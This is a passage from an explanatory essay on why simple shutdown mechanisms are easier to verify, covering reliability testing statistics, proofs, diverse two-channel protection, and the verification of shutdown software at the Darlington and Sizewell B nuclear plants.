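Timing is sometimes part of the task. If the vessel's shutdown mechanism has to ignore any spike shorter than half a second but trip within one second of a real rise, every possible design has to keep track of time. Wassyng and colleagues therefore count relaxing the timing requirements as a way to reduce the complexity of the problem itself.

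A small program can also depend on a large one. The laptop's trip code might be ten lines long, but it runs only when the operating system gives it processor time, and the laptop may be busy installing an update. The trip therefore relies on millions of lines of code that nobody at the factory has checked. HSE counts the pipe to a pressure gauge as part of the sensor, and by the same reasoning the operating system is part of the protection system. The FAA also warns that an item built entirely from simple items may itself be complex.

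A designer can remove most of this dependence by running the program alone on a small chip or by using relays. Machines that need an operating system can use a *microkernel*, which confines the most critical functions, such as protecting each program's memory, to a small core with a narrow interface to everything else. Wassyng and colleagues describe this as a less drastic form of separation and mention that one such kernel, seL4, has been formally verified. Even a program on a bare chip depends on the tools engineers used to produce it. The FAA applies its guidance on assessing design tools to simple chips as well as complex ones, since a tool can introduce errors that were not in the design.

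Finally, simple logic can depend on a limit that is very hard to calculate. To set the limits for a nuclear shutdown system, analysts have to work out how the reactor would behave in an accident and how early a trip must start to prevent damage. Wassyng and colleagues say that these analyses are not simple and that researchers are still working on how to show that the scientific software behind them is correct. They conjecture that part of the complexity of protecting the reactor has moved out of the shutdown system and into the calculation of its limits.

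Doing the physics in advance to set a fixed limit is a fairly good way to keep a shutdown system simple. Analysts can spend months on the calculation, compare it with experiments and add a margin for error, whereas the shutdown system may have only a fraction of a second to respond. However, a fixed limit has to be low enough for the worst conditions, which can restrict the plant's power at other times. A computer that recalculated the limit continuously could allow the plant to produce more power, but it would put the physics back into the shutdown system.

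But a wrong limit can defeat every channel at once. The NRC observed in 2012 that some apparent software errors come from requirements that misrepresent the physical process, and gave this as another reason to use diverse protection. A second trip that measured the vessel's temperature might make up for a wrong pressure limit, but only if someone had calculated the temperature limit independently.

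## Why a simple mechanism is easier to verify

The case for simple shutdown mechanisms has four premises. Regulators often demand failure rates too low to demonstrate by testing alone. Engineers can make up the difference only by checking every case or by understanding the design completely. This work grows much faster than the size of the design. A shutdown mechanism can stay small enough for engineers to finish the work, but a controller usually can't. If all four are true, people can have good reasons for trusting the shutdown mechanism that they can't have for trusting the controller. All four need qualifying, and the claim about testing is false for some machines, including the steam vessel.

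### How much testing can show

Suppose a small computer trips the steam vessel, with an unknown probability of failure on demand, *p*. Engineers test it with simulated demands, such as a jammed controller or a closed steam outlet, chosen at random in the same proportions as in real life. The computer passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

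To be 99 per cent confident that the pfd is below 0.001, the engineers need enough tests that a computer with a pfd of exactly 0.001 would have only a 1 per cent chance of passing them all. For a confidence level *C*, this means:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*, so *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

With *C* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.001, *n* is 4,603. For a pfd of 0.0001, it is 46,050. If each simulated demand takes a minute, testing takes about three days for the weaker claim and a month for the stronger one. The computer has to pass every test. If it fails one, the engineers will normally fix the fault and start again, since the fix may have introduced a new fault.

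A month of testing is practical, so testing alone can support a fairly strong claim about the vessel. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider such testing feasible for probabilities of failure on demand down to about 0.0001. If the vessel has one demand a year, that means an average of one missed demand in 10,000 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that this is practical in every case.

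Some protection systems need a much lower pfd. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) reports a claimed pfd of one in a billion for the combined safety systems of one British reactor design. Showing this with 99 per cent confidence would take more than 8,700 years at one test a minute.

An aircraft needs its flight computers all the time, so engineers count failures per hour instead of per demand. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that, with no other information, the chance of a system running another *t* hours without a failure after *t*₀ failure-free hours is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and find that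 the test would have to last about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies side by side would still take more than a century.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a single copy would take over a million years, because they allow a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. But if a computer receives a new input only once a month, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they find that 16 days of testing would be enough. Protection systems can be tested quickly for a similar reason, since a tester can simulate in a minute a demand that would come once a year in the factory.

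Even a large number of tests can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the test equipment has to reproduce the real environment, the mix of tests has to match real operation, and each result has to be correctly judged a pass or a fail. Testers of the vessel might mostly simulate slow rises in pressure because those are easy to set up, even though the most likely demand is a heater jammed at full power. If the engineers think there is a 5 per cent chance that they chose the wrong mix, their 99 per cent confidence may drop to about 94 per cent. They may also doubt that the tests were independent of one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to include that doubt in the calculation. Some of these doubts are matters of judgement, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues think expert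 judgement will inevitably remain an important part of safety claims (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011).

Software is also harder to test than most physical things. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will hold a 20-tonne one, but a program that trips at pressures of 10.5 and 11 bar might still fail to trip at 10.7. Littlewood and Strigini describe this as a lack of continuity, and it means engineers can't test the worst case and assume the program will handle milder ones.

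A program usually fails less often as engineers remove its faults, but the remaining faults get harder to find because those that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the trend in six programs from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet their aircraft target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

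### Adding what engineers already know

The figure of 115,000 years applies when test results are the only evidence about a system. Engineers who have studied the design know more, and a method called *conservative Bayesian inference* lets them combine that knowledge with the test results.

Suppose an assessor has examined the vessel's trip computer and is 95 per cent sure that no fault in it could make it miss a demand. If there is a fault, the assessor has no idea what the pfd is. The computer then passes 1,000 random tests. A faulty computer with a pfd of 0.1 would almost certainly have failed at least one of them, while one with a pfd of one in ten million would almost certainly have passed them all but would do very little harm. The worst value is about 0.001, where the computer has a 37 per cent chance of passing every test and still fails often enough to matter. The assessor assumes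 this value, which makes the method conservative.

The chance that the computer is faulty and passes all the tests is then 0.05 × 0.37, or about 0.018, compared with a 0.95 chance that it has no fault. Once it has passed, the chance that it is faulty is therefore about 1.9 per cent. Multiplying this by the assumed pfd of 0.001 gives a chance of about 1 in 50,000 that it misses the next demand. A person who began with no opinion about the computer would put that chance at about 1 in 1,000 after the same tests.

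Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb for systems that run continuously. If engineers begin with 95 per cent confidence that a system has no faults, *n* hours of failure-free testing make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. They combine this rule with gradual deployment. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in total in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing could support a claim about that year. The first year's flying then provides evidence for the second, when more aircraft are in service. They acknowledge that the earliest passengers face a somewhat higher risk. The method also assumes that the future will be like the past, and a software update can suddenly make that assumption false.

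Most of the benefit comes from the initial 95 per cent confidence. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that should have a median time to failure of a million hours but will be tested for only a thousand. After the test, the testers could believe the system meets that target only if they more or less believed it beforehand. Testing also can't be relied on to raise confidence that a program has no faults at all. Zhao and colleagues report that in the worst case, even an infinite run of successes leaves this confidence unchanged, because a program with a tiny probability of failure on demand would produce the same run.

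### Reasons that cover every case

If testing can't provide the initial confidence, the developer's track record might. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects, a person with no other information should give it a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding in the next one. Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92 per cent. This is probably too high, because the next project may differ from the others in an important way, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

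If the design is small enough, engineers can test every case, as they can with the eight combinations of signals that the vessel's three voting relays can receive. Otherwise they need a proof that covers all the cases together.

The computer that reads three pressures as numbers can receive 69 billion combinations of readings. If it should trip the vessel when at least two readings are above the limit, the programmer can have it sort the three readings and trip when the middle one is above the limit. If the middle reading is above the limit, the highest is too, so at least two are. If it isn't, the lowest isn't either, so at most one reading is above the limit. These last two sentences cover all 69 billion combinations, and they would still be enough if each reading could take a million values.

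Verifying a program that stores information from one cycle to the next takes an extra step. Suppose the trip has to stay on until somebody presses a reset button. An engineer can prove that if the trip is on at the start of a program cycle and nobody presses the button, it is still on at the end. Each cycle starts in the state in which the last one finished, so the trip stays on for any number of cycles until somebody presses the button. Computer scientists call a property that every cycle preserves an *invariant*. In practice, engineers have to prove such properties about the actual code, including the part that sorts the readings, and they use software to check each step because people make mistakes in long proofs.

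Littlewood and Strigini point out that the checking software can be wrong too. They add that someone who finds an error in a proof learns almost nothing about the program, which might fail constantly or never. Butler and Finelli raise a deeper difficulty. No experiment could show that proof achieves a rate of one failure in a billion hours, for the same reason that no test can, so people who prefer proof to other methods must rely on reasoning they can't check by experiment. The objection is fair, but it applies to every method at such low failure rates, and a proof at least gives reasons that a second person can examine.

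Engineers can also understand a design without a complete proof. Aircraft makers have mostly relied on detailed requirements, reviews, analysis and extensive testing. Littlewood and Rushby argue that these methods are best understood as evidence that the software might contain no dangerous faults at all, and that the good record of aircraft software supports this view. Engineers therefore have some choice about how to make up for the limits of testing, but the more convincing options all require them to know how the design works.

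### How the work grows with size

Each yes-or-no signal to a mechanism doubles the number of cases to test, and so does each bit, the smallest unit of storage, in its memory. The table shows how long it would take engineers to test the vessel's trip at a million cases a second.

| What the trip depends on | Number of cases | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| Three sensors for pressure | 2³ = 8 | 8 millionths of a second |
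| Three sensors for each of four quantities | 2¹² = 4,096 | 4 thousandths of a second |
| The same 12 sensors and 64 bits of memory | 2⁷⁶, or about 7.6 × 10²² | over two billion years |

Sixty-four bits can hold eight letters of text, or the date and time of the last trip. A controller might have billions of bits. Wassyng and colleagues argue that almost any method of verification, whether by testing or by proof, gets exponentially harder as a system grows. In their view, a control system with ten times as much code as a safety system is exponentially harder to analyse, rather than ten times harder.

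This probably overstates the problem for a well-organised design. If each of the vessel's four quantities can cause a trip by itself, engineers can check them one at a time, in 4 × 8 = 32 cases instead of 4,096. If the computer uses its 64 bits only to display the time of the last trip, they don't affect the decision and engineers can ignore them. Engineers can use facts like these to simplify a proof, so the effort depends on both the number of parts in a design and how many of them affect one another.

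However, somebody has to show that the parts don't affect one another. The four quantities might share a routine for reading sensors, or an error in the display might overwrite the memory that holds the pressure limit. Bloomfield and Rushby also expect engineers to show that any code the requirements don't call for is harmless. A programmer who needs a few trigonometric functions may install a whole library, and someone then has to show why each unused function can't interfere. Large programs contain many such extras. The effort usually grows faster than the program does, though perhaps not exponentially in every case.

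The seL4 microkernel shows that software can be formally verified even when its task is much harder than comparing a pressure with a limit. It shares a computer's memory and processor among programs that may be faulty or hostile. The proof took specialists years and is many times longer than the code. They also designed the kernel to make the proof easier, for example by restricting the points at which it could be interrupted. The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code worked correctly.

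Engineers can therefore verify software that is far from trivial if they are willing to pay for it, so a shutdown mechanism doesn't have to be as simple as three relays. But seL4 is still tiny compared with an ordinary operating system. In 2012, Wassyng and colleagues considered building and certifying a safety system of under 100,000 lines of code very different from doing the same for one of several hundred thousand lines, let alone millions. Cheaper methods of proof would make larger systems practical to verify and so weaken the case for simplicity.

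### Keeping the mechanism small

Stopping a machine is usually a smaller task than running it, so a shutdown mechanism can start out small, but it doesn't always stay small. Littlewood and Strigini observe that designers often turn to software to get around the limits of hardware, then use its flexibility to add features that make the product more complicated. Building everything in hardware wouldn't solve this by itself, because hardware that performs an equally complicated task may be just as hard to check. It might help indirectly, since adding a feature to a circuit takes enough work that designers consider whether they need it.

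According to Wassyng and colleagues, designers can keep a safety system small by cutting features and inputs, giving it a rudimentary display, removing its connections to other systems, avoiding concurrent processes, and even leaving out error handling. Some of these cuts give up some safety. If the vessel's trip computer tested its own sensors every hour, it would find dormant faults much sooner than a yearly inspection would. But the code for this test has to take control of the sensors, store the results and restore everything to its previous state, and a mistake in it could leave the trip disconnected.

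Littlewood and Rushby describe a British reactor whose main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, including extensive self-testing. Nobody thought it plausible that software of that size was free of faults, so the reactor also has a second, much simpler protection system that doesn't depend on software. A plant that can afford two systems can put the useful features in one and keep the other small enough to check.

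### Why two failure rates don't multiply

Programs generally don't fail independently, so the reliability of such a pair can't simply be worked out by multiplication. If each program misses one demand in 1,000, multiplying gives a one-in-a-million chance that both miss the same demand, but that figure is correct only if their failures are independent. The table of voting rules for the vessel's sensors used the same arithmetic, on the assumption that the sensors failed independently.

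Suppose one demand in 100 on the vessel is a very fast rise in pressure. Each program misses a tenth of the fast rises and catches everything else, so each has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. On a fast rise, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they both miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of all demands. That is a hundred times worse than the one in a million found by multiplying their pfds, because the same demands are difficult for both programs, even though the two teams never met and neither program affects the other.

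In 1986 the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and published the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They obtained 27 programs that different people had written separately to one specification, and ran them on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that a program failed on 0.07 per cent of the inputs on average. Several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the researchers rejected independence with 99 per cent confidence. Supporters of the multi-version approach criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Other researchers' experiments have since confirmed the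 main result.

The experiment is evidence against multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities, but not against using a second program. Littlewood and Rushby note that a second version can improve reliability considerably on average, and that Airbus aircraft have flown for many years with diverse flight-control software, apparently without a critical failure in that software. But engineers have no way to measure how much reliability a particular pair has gained, and Butler and Finelli show why testing won't provide one. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test the pair for a century and probably never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the programs were independent and claim one joint failure in ten billion hours, which would be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

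Cost used to limit the use of multiple versions of a program, since three cost about three times as much to write as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than versions written by different people, so the old objection about common mistakes still seems relevant.

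### A channel that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by making a different kind of claim about the simple channel. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B, and suppose either can trip the vessel by itself. Engineers estimate a pfd for A as usual, but for B they estimate the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it would miss at least one demand. They can estimate this only because B is simple enough to examine thoroughly.

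The vessel is in danger only if both channels miss the same demand. If B is perfect, that can't happen. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B misses every demand that A misses. The pair can therefore fail only if A misses the demand and B is imperfect, which gives:

pfd of the pair ≤ (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

If A has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001 and there is a 1 per cent chance that B is imperfect, the pair has a pfd of at most 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001. Engineers would need about 4.6 million failure-free tests to show this by testing the pair directly.

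The two quantities can be multiplied because they are of different kinds. Whether A misses a demand depends on which demand arrives, while whether B is perfect was settled when its designers finished it. Learning that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether today's demand is a difficult one. Two pfds can't be multiplied in this way because B's failure on today's demand would be strong evidence that the demand is difficult.

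The result holds only if the two channels share almost nothing, so a common pressure sensor would need separate treatment. The calculation covers only design mistakes, so engineers have to add the chance that parts wear out. B has to be perfect with respect to the real danger, not only its written specification. If engineers find a single fault in B during its final verification, they can no longer claim it is perfect and have to replace the whole channel instead of fixing the fault. The pair will also have more spurious trips than A alone, like any one-out-of-two system.

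Nobody knows the two numbers exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be connected. If A fails a test, the assessor may wonder whether its designers misunderstood the vessel, and whether B's designers made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for the chance of a problem that defeats both channels. They suggest a value of 0.00001 for *C*, which is also the limit recommended to British nuclear assessors for claims about common-cause faults. The pfd in the example then rises from 0.000001 to 0.000011. More than 90 per cent of it comes from *C*, so making either channel ten times better would hardly change the total.

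The mathematics is sound, but it is also unclear how to arrive at a figure such as 1 per cent for the chance that B is imperfect, and the choice is still largely a matter of opinion. Zhao and colleagues suggest imagining all the programs that similar teams might have written for the same task with the same methods, and asking what fraction would contain a fault, but nobody can collect that sample. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it could not yet do so for any. By 2012 Littlewood and Rushby regarded figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 as credible, while acknowledging that people had no experience of assessing the chance of imperfection.

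Zhao and colleagues propose a weaker claim about B that is easier to support with a long run of successful tests. They call a channel *quasi-perfect* if its pfd is below some very small number ε, so that it will probably never fail in the life of the plant. Claiming quasi-perfection instead of perfection adds a term of at most ε to the bound. If ε is one in ten million, the pfd of 0.000001 in the example becomes 0.0000011, before adding *C*.

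### A correct proof of the wrong thing

A proof shows that a design meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its four engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, and the tanks for the other two were very low, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on the aircraft. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the aircraft followed whichever one its software rated as healthier. The computer it followed was giving the right commands, but a fault in that computer prevented them from reaching the pumps.

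The aircraft also had a separate, simpler device that measured the fuel levels and warned when they were too low. The computer that displayed warnings to the crew ignored this device unless both pumping computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the pumping computers had better information. The crew declared an emergency and landed safely at Amsterdam. They would have received no warning even if engineers had proved that the warning computer followed its rules, because the mistake was in the rules.

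Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a simple monitor should check a property taken directly from the safety analysis of the whole machine rather than the detailed requirements of one component. For the steam vessel, that property might be "the heater is never on when the pressure is above 10 bar", whereas a component requirement might be "the computer sends a trip signal when its reading is above 10 bar". An engineer who knows boilers but not programming could read the whole-machine property and object to it. That property is also harder to prove. Checking the computer's code can't establish that the gauge reads correctly or that the contactor opens, so engineers also have to inspect and test the equipment.

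## Verifying the shutdown software at Darlington and Sizewell B

The Darlington nuclear station in Ontario was almost ready to start up in 1989, but its regulator would not license it until somebody showed that the shutdown software was correct. Although the programs were fairly short and engineers had already tested them extensively, checking them against their requirements took about 35 person-years. A few years later, regulators in England had to judge a much longer shutdown program at Sizewell B, but that plant also had a second protection system with no software.

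### Putting the trip decision in software

In 1982 Ontario Hydro, the utility that owned Darlington, asked Canada's nuclear regulator whether it could use computers to determine when to trip the reactors. The regulator, then called the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no objection in principle, but asked the utility to keep the system as simple as past designs. For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) interviewed people on both the utility's and the regulator's sides. Ontario Hydro had expected computers to be cheaper, easier to change late in the project, and able to detect their own faults. Computers could also do more complicated trip calculations, which would let the reactors run closer to their limits. The utility expected to save C$1 million.

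Each reactor at Darlington has two shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing solution, or "poison", into the heavy water around the fuel. Each system has three channels and trips when two signal danger. The designers gave the two systems separate sensors and cables, different makes of computer and different programming languages, mainly Fortran for the rods and Pascal for the poison. Each system had to be available more than 99.9% of the time.

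The regulator had never had to judge shutdown software before. In 1985 its auditors found that the developers sometimes departed from their own plan and had started coding before issuing the specification. By March 1987 the regulator had found discrepancies in the documents and could not tell whether the programs met the requirements. It hired David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Queen's University in Ontario.

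Parnas complained mainly that nobody could review the software properly. The specification mixed English with informal algorithms and left some matters to engineering judgement, and programmers without a nuclear background didn't always read it as a nuclear engineer would. He recommended restructuring the programs. Ontario Hydro refused, because the code had a good test history and copied the design of a trusted hardware system at its Bruce station, and a rewrite might introduce new mistakes. Both positions were reasonable, and by January 1989 the two sides had reached a stalemate. Parnas then proposed leaving the programs largely as they were and inspecting them using tables.

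### Requirements as a table

The method is easiest to see on the steam vessel. Suppose the trip has to cut the heater's power when the pressure passes 10 bar, and keep it off until the pressure has come back down and somebody presses a reset button. In Parnas's style, an engineer would write this as:

| Condition | Heater power |
|---|---|
| Pressure above 10 bar | Off |
| Pressure at or below 10 bar, and reset button pressed | On |
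| Pressure at or below 10 bar, and reset button not pressed | No change |

In every possible situation, at least one row of a table like this must apply (completeness), and two rows must never apply at once (disjointness). This table meets both rules because the pressure is either above 10 bar or not, and if it isn't, the button is either pressed or not. If the engineer had written "below 10 bar" in the last two rows, no row would cover a pressure of exactly 10 bar. If the first row had instead been "10 bar or above", the table would require the heater to be both off and on at exactly 10 bar with the button pressed. Either mistake is easy to miss in a paragraph of English, but a reviewer or a computer can check a table for both.

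Wassyng and Lawford (2003), in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, give an example from Darlington. Operators use one button to request a particular trip limit and another to cancel it. The table must include a row for both buttons pressed together, a case the designers might otherwise never have considered. In that case, the request takes precedence. A more detailed table covers a stuck button, which also counts as a request.

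Richard Taylor, who reviewed the work for the regulator, told Craigen and colleagues that the tables took more effort to write than English because they forced people to make decisions like these. He took a month or two to become expert at reading them. Some people at Ontario Hydro and the reactor's designer found it easier to get a rough idea of the system from the English version, but thought the tables gave them a far better understanding of it.

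### Comparing the table with the code

Three teams did the inspection. The first wrote tables of what the software should do. The second worked from the code and wrote a table for each routine, giving its outputs directly in terms of its inputs. The third compared the two sets of tables.

A programmer might have written the vessel's trip like this: if the reset button is pressed, turn the heater on; otherwise, if the pressure is above 10 bar, turn it off. That looks harmless. Setting out every case shows the problem:

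| Pressure | Reset button | What the requirements say | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 bar | Not pressed | Off | Off |
| Above 10 bar | Pressed | Off | On |
| 10 bar or below | Not pressed | No change | No change |
| 10 bar or below | Pressed | On | On |

In the second row, the program keeps the heater on at any pressure while the button is held or stuck down. It would still pass thousands of tests in which the pressure rises and the button is not pressed. The fix is to check the pressure before the button.

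With that repair, the two columns agree in all four rows. Since the rows cover every pressure and both positions of the button, the engineers have proved that the program matches the requirements for all inputs, including ones they never tested. The proof also requires the program and the requirements to start in the same state, because "No change" keeps the previous output.

Like any proof, the comparison does not show whether 10 bar is the right limit. It also assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully and that the computer runs it quickly enough. In a talk after he retired, Bill Kelly, an engineer who worked on the verification, said the process concentrated on meeting requirements instead of objectives and ignored real issues such as the compiler and timing (Kelly, in *Parnas Tables*). He is probably too harsh about timing, since Craigen and colleagues report that the teams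 analysed concurrent processes separately from the tables.

The tables for Darlington were also much bigger than the vessel's. Kelly shows one routine that averages the readings of neutron detectors in groups of three. Only 34 of its 433 lines are executable instructions, and nearly all the rest are comments and declarations. The matching tables would fill about 21 pages. Several of the 34 lines only check that the routines are running in the right order. Parnas considered some of the self-checking code meaningless, and the reactor's designer eventually agreed to remove it.

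### What the inspection found, and what it cost

Inspection of the rod system began in August 1989, and in November the regulator allowed the first reactor to run at 1 per cent power. Inspection of the poison system followed in January 1990, and the licence for full power came in February. At one point 25 to 30 people were working on the verification. They had no specialised tools and wrote many of the tables in Microsoft Excel. Alan Wassyng, a contractor hired for six weeks, stayed for nearly ten months. The specifications, code and proofs filled 25 three-inch binders for each shutdown system.

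Participants disagree about whether the verification made the reactors safer. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that the inspection found a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documents, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Craigen and colleagues also conclude that engineers changed the code in a few places where safety was an issue. Ontario Hydro and the reactor's designer maintained that nobody had found a safety-related problem and that they needed the formal methods only to get the licence. Kelly writes that the spending did not increase safety.

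The disagreement is hard to settle without knowing how likely the error Parnas reported was to prevent a trip. But even one major error after a thorough test programme is evidence that the testing was not enough. The tests may also have been less useful than they looked. When Parnas visited the station and asked to see a test result, he found a discrepancy in it. Staff were checking the results by hand and were several months behind.

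The estimates of cost differ too. Craigen and colleagues put the total cost of the shutdown computers, including hardware, at about C$16 million. A quarter of that, C$4 million, went on verification, which was four times what computers had been expected to save. Kelly puts verification alone at more than $18 million, which he calculates as 60 × 60 × 52 × 100, apparently 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. The lower figure seems more reliable, because it comes from interviews with the project's managers two years afterwards and fits the estimate of 35 person-years, at about C$114,000 each.

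On either estimate, the delay probably cost more than the verification. Craigen and colleagues report that the shutdown software delayed the licence by at least two or three months and perhaps as much as a year, while Ontario Hydro paid C$20 million a month in interest. That comes to C$40–60 million for the shorter delay and C$240 million for a full year. The software may not have caused all of the delay, since the station also had trouble with vibration and bearings. Ontario Hydro considered going back to hardware, but obtaining the parts would have taken a year. Craigen and colleagues conclude that the utility and the reactor's designer would have dropped the software if hardware had been a realistic alternative.

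### How long the programs were

Kelly says Darlington had 7,000 lines of Fortran and 13,000 lines of Pascal. Other sources give quite different numbers. Craigen and colleagues noticed the inconsistency at the time and asked for an exact line count for the rod system's software, with comments (notes for human readers that the computer ignores) listed separately.

| Software for the rod system | Fortran lines | Assembler lines |
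|---|---|---|
| Original, executable lines only | 1,362 | 1,185 |
| Original, with comments | 14,427 | 7,706 |
| Redesigned version, with comments | about 33,000 | about 7,000 |

Most of the variation in line counts comes from comments, which make up about nine-tenths of the original Fortran. The rest comes from confusing the original software with the later redesign, and counts for one shutdown system with counts for both. Kelly's figure of 7,000 lines of Fortran matches neither count for the original and may come from an earlier version or a different way of counting. The figure of 30,000 to 40,000 lines, which people compare with the much larger control software, probably also includes comments.

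Without comments, the rod system's program was about 2,500 lines, or roughly 50 printed pages. A programmer could read that in a day, but proving that it did the right thing in every case took a large team months.

### Designing software so that people can check it

In its letter of February 1990, the regulator called the software acceptable for the present but unsuitable in the longer term, and asked for a redesign as a condition of the licence. Ontario Hydro had chosen software partly because it was easy to change, but *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) explains that the first licence allowed no changes, because judging the safety of a change might have meant repeating the whole verification.

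Ontario Hydro's redesign in the 1990s used Parnas's principle of *information hiding*. Designers list the things likely to change, such as a type of sensor, and confine each one to a single module. If the sensor changes, only that module needs new code. Ontario Hydro's engineers also did some proofs for a range of values. For example, if engineers had proved the vessel's trip correct for any limit between 9 and 11 bar, they could lower the limit from 10 to 9.5 bar without a new proof.

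Some of the rules existed only to make the proofs easier. Each routine had to read all its inputs, then calculate, then set its outputs, so no input could change during the calculation. The designers also split the verification into two smaller steps, comparing the code with a detailed design and comparing that design with the requirements.

For the second step they used PVS, a *theorem prover*, a program that helps people construct logical proofs and checks each step. Custom tools turned the tables in the project's Word documents into statements to prove in PVS. Lawford and Wassyng report that the engineers verified about 70 per cent of the design's 200 or so blocks this way. The others mostly involved timing or the order in which the program ran, and the engineers argued by hand that those were correct.

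The engineers also repeated by hand everything they had done with PVS, because a fault in the prover could have hidden a fault in the software. PVS was still useful when something changed, since they could rerun all the proofs overnight and see in the morning which ones had failed. They kept testing the real machine as well, because the proofs covered only a model of the system.

The regulator agreed on the method with Ontario Hydro in advance, then checked part of the finished work in detail instead of having to recheck all of it. The developers couldn't predict which part the regulator would choose, so they had to do all the work properly.

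Wassyng and colleagues consider the new process much more effective than the original verification, which they think gave tabular methods an undeserved reputation for being expensive. They helped to develop the new process, so they aren't neutral. But Craigen and colleagues had blamed most of the original cost on proofs done by hand and on people learning the method as they worked, and the redesign reduced both problems to some extent. The 35 person-years spent at Darlington, where verification was left until the end, are therefore probably a poor guide to the work needed to verify a small program designed for verification.

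### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor on the Suffolk coast, started up in 1995. Its primary protection system uses computers running about 100,000 lines of code. Its secondary system does the same kind of job with directly wired switches. Each system has four channels and acts when two of them signal danger.

A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The secondary system probably covers less because rare faults need less protection. If a protection system misses one demand in 1,000, a fault that happens once in 10,000 years will go unanswered about once in ten million years, but a fault that happens every year will go unanswered about once in 1,000 years. That is far too often for a reactor, so frequent faults need a second system.

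In January 1993 the British Computer Society sent the nuclear inspectorate an open letter about Sizewell B's primary system. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reports that the society called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a 100,000-line program. The society also saw gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, so some errors might remain, and it suggested upgrading the secondary system. The operator, Nuclear Electric, welcomed the suggestions but replied that its overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

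The inspectorate had already said that it would not allow the software into use until Nuclear Electric made an acceptable case for it (Hansard's *Sizewell B*). Part of that case was another inspection done after the software was written, which Ward (1993) describes in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*. Analysts used a tool called MALPAS, which examines code mathematically without running it. In 2020 engineers chose MALPAS again for the protection software of two new British reactors at Hinkley Point (Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*).

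Nuclear Electric could not have answered the society by adding more channels, because a fifth computer running the same program would contain the same mistakes as the other four. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, found that the two protection systems met their reliability targets, but that common-cause failures, rather than random part failures, limited the reliability that anyone could claim.

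The reactor's record since then does not settle the argument either. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2025) reports that the operator has concluded that the plant is safe to run until at least 2035. But a good safety record is weak evidence of a low probability of failure on demand (pfd). If the primary system had faced one real demand a year for 30 years and met them all, that would show with 99 per cent confidence only that it fails on fewer than about one demand in seven.

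### What the second system is worth

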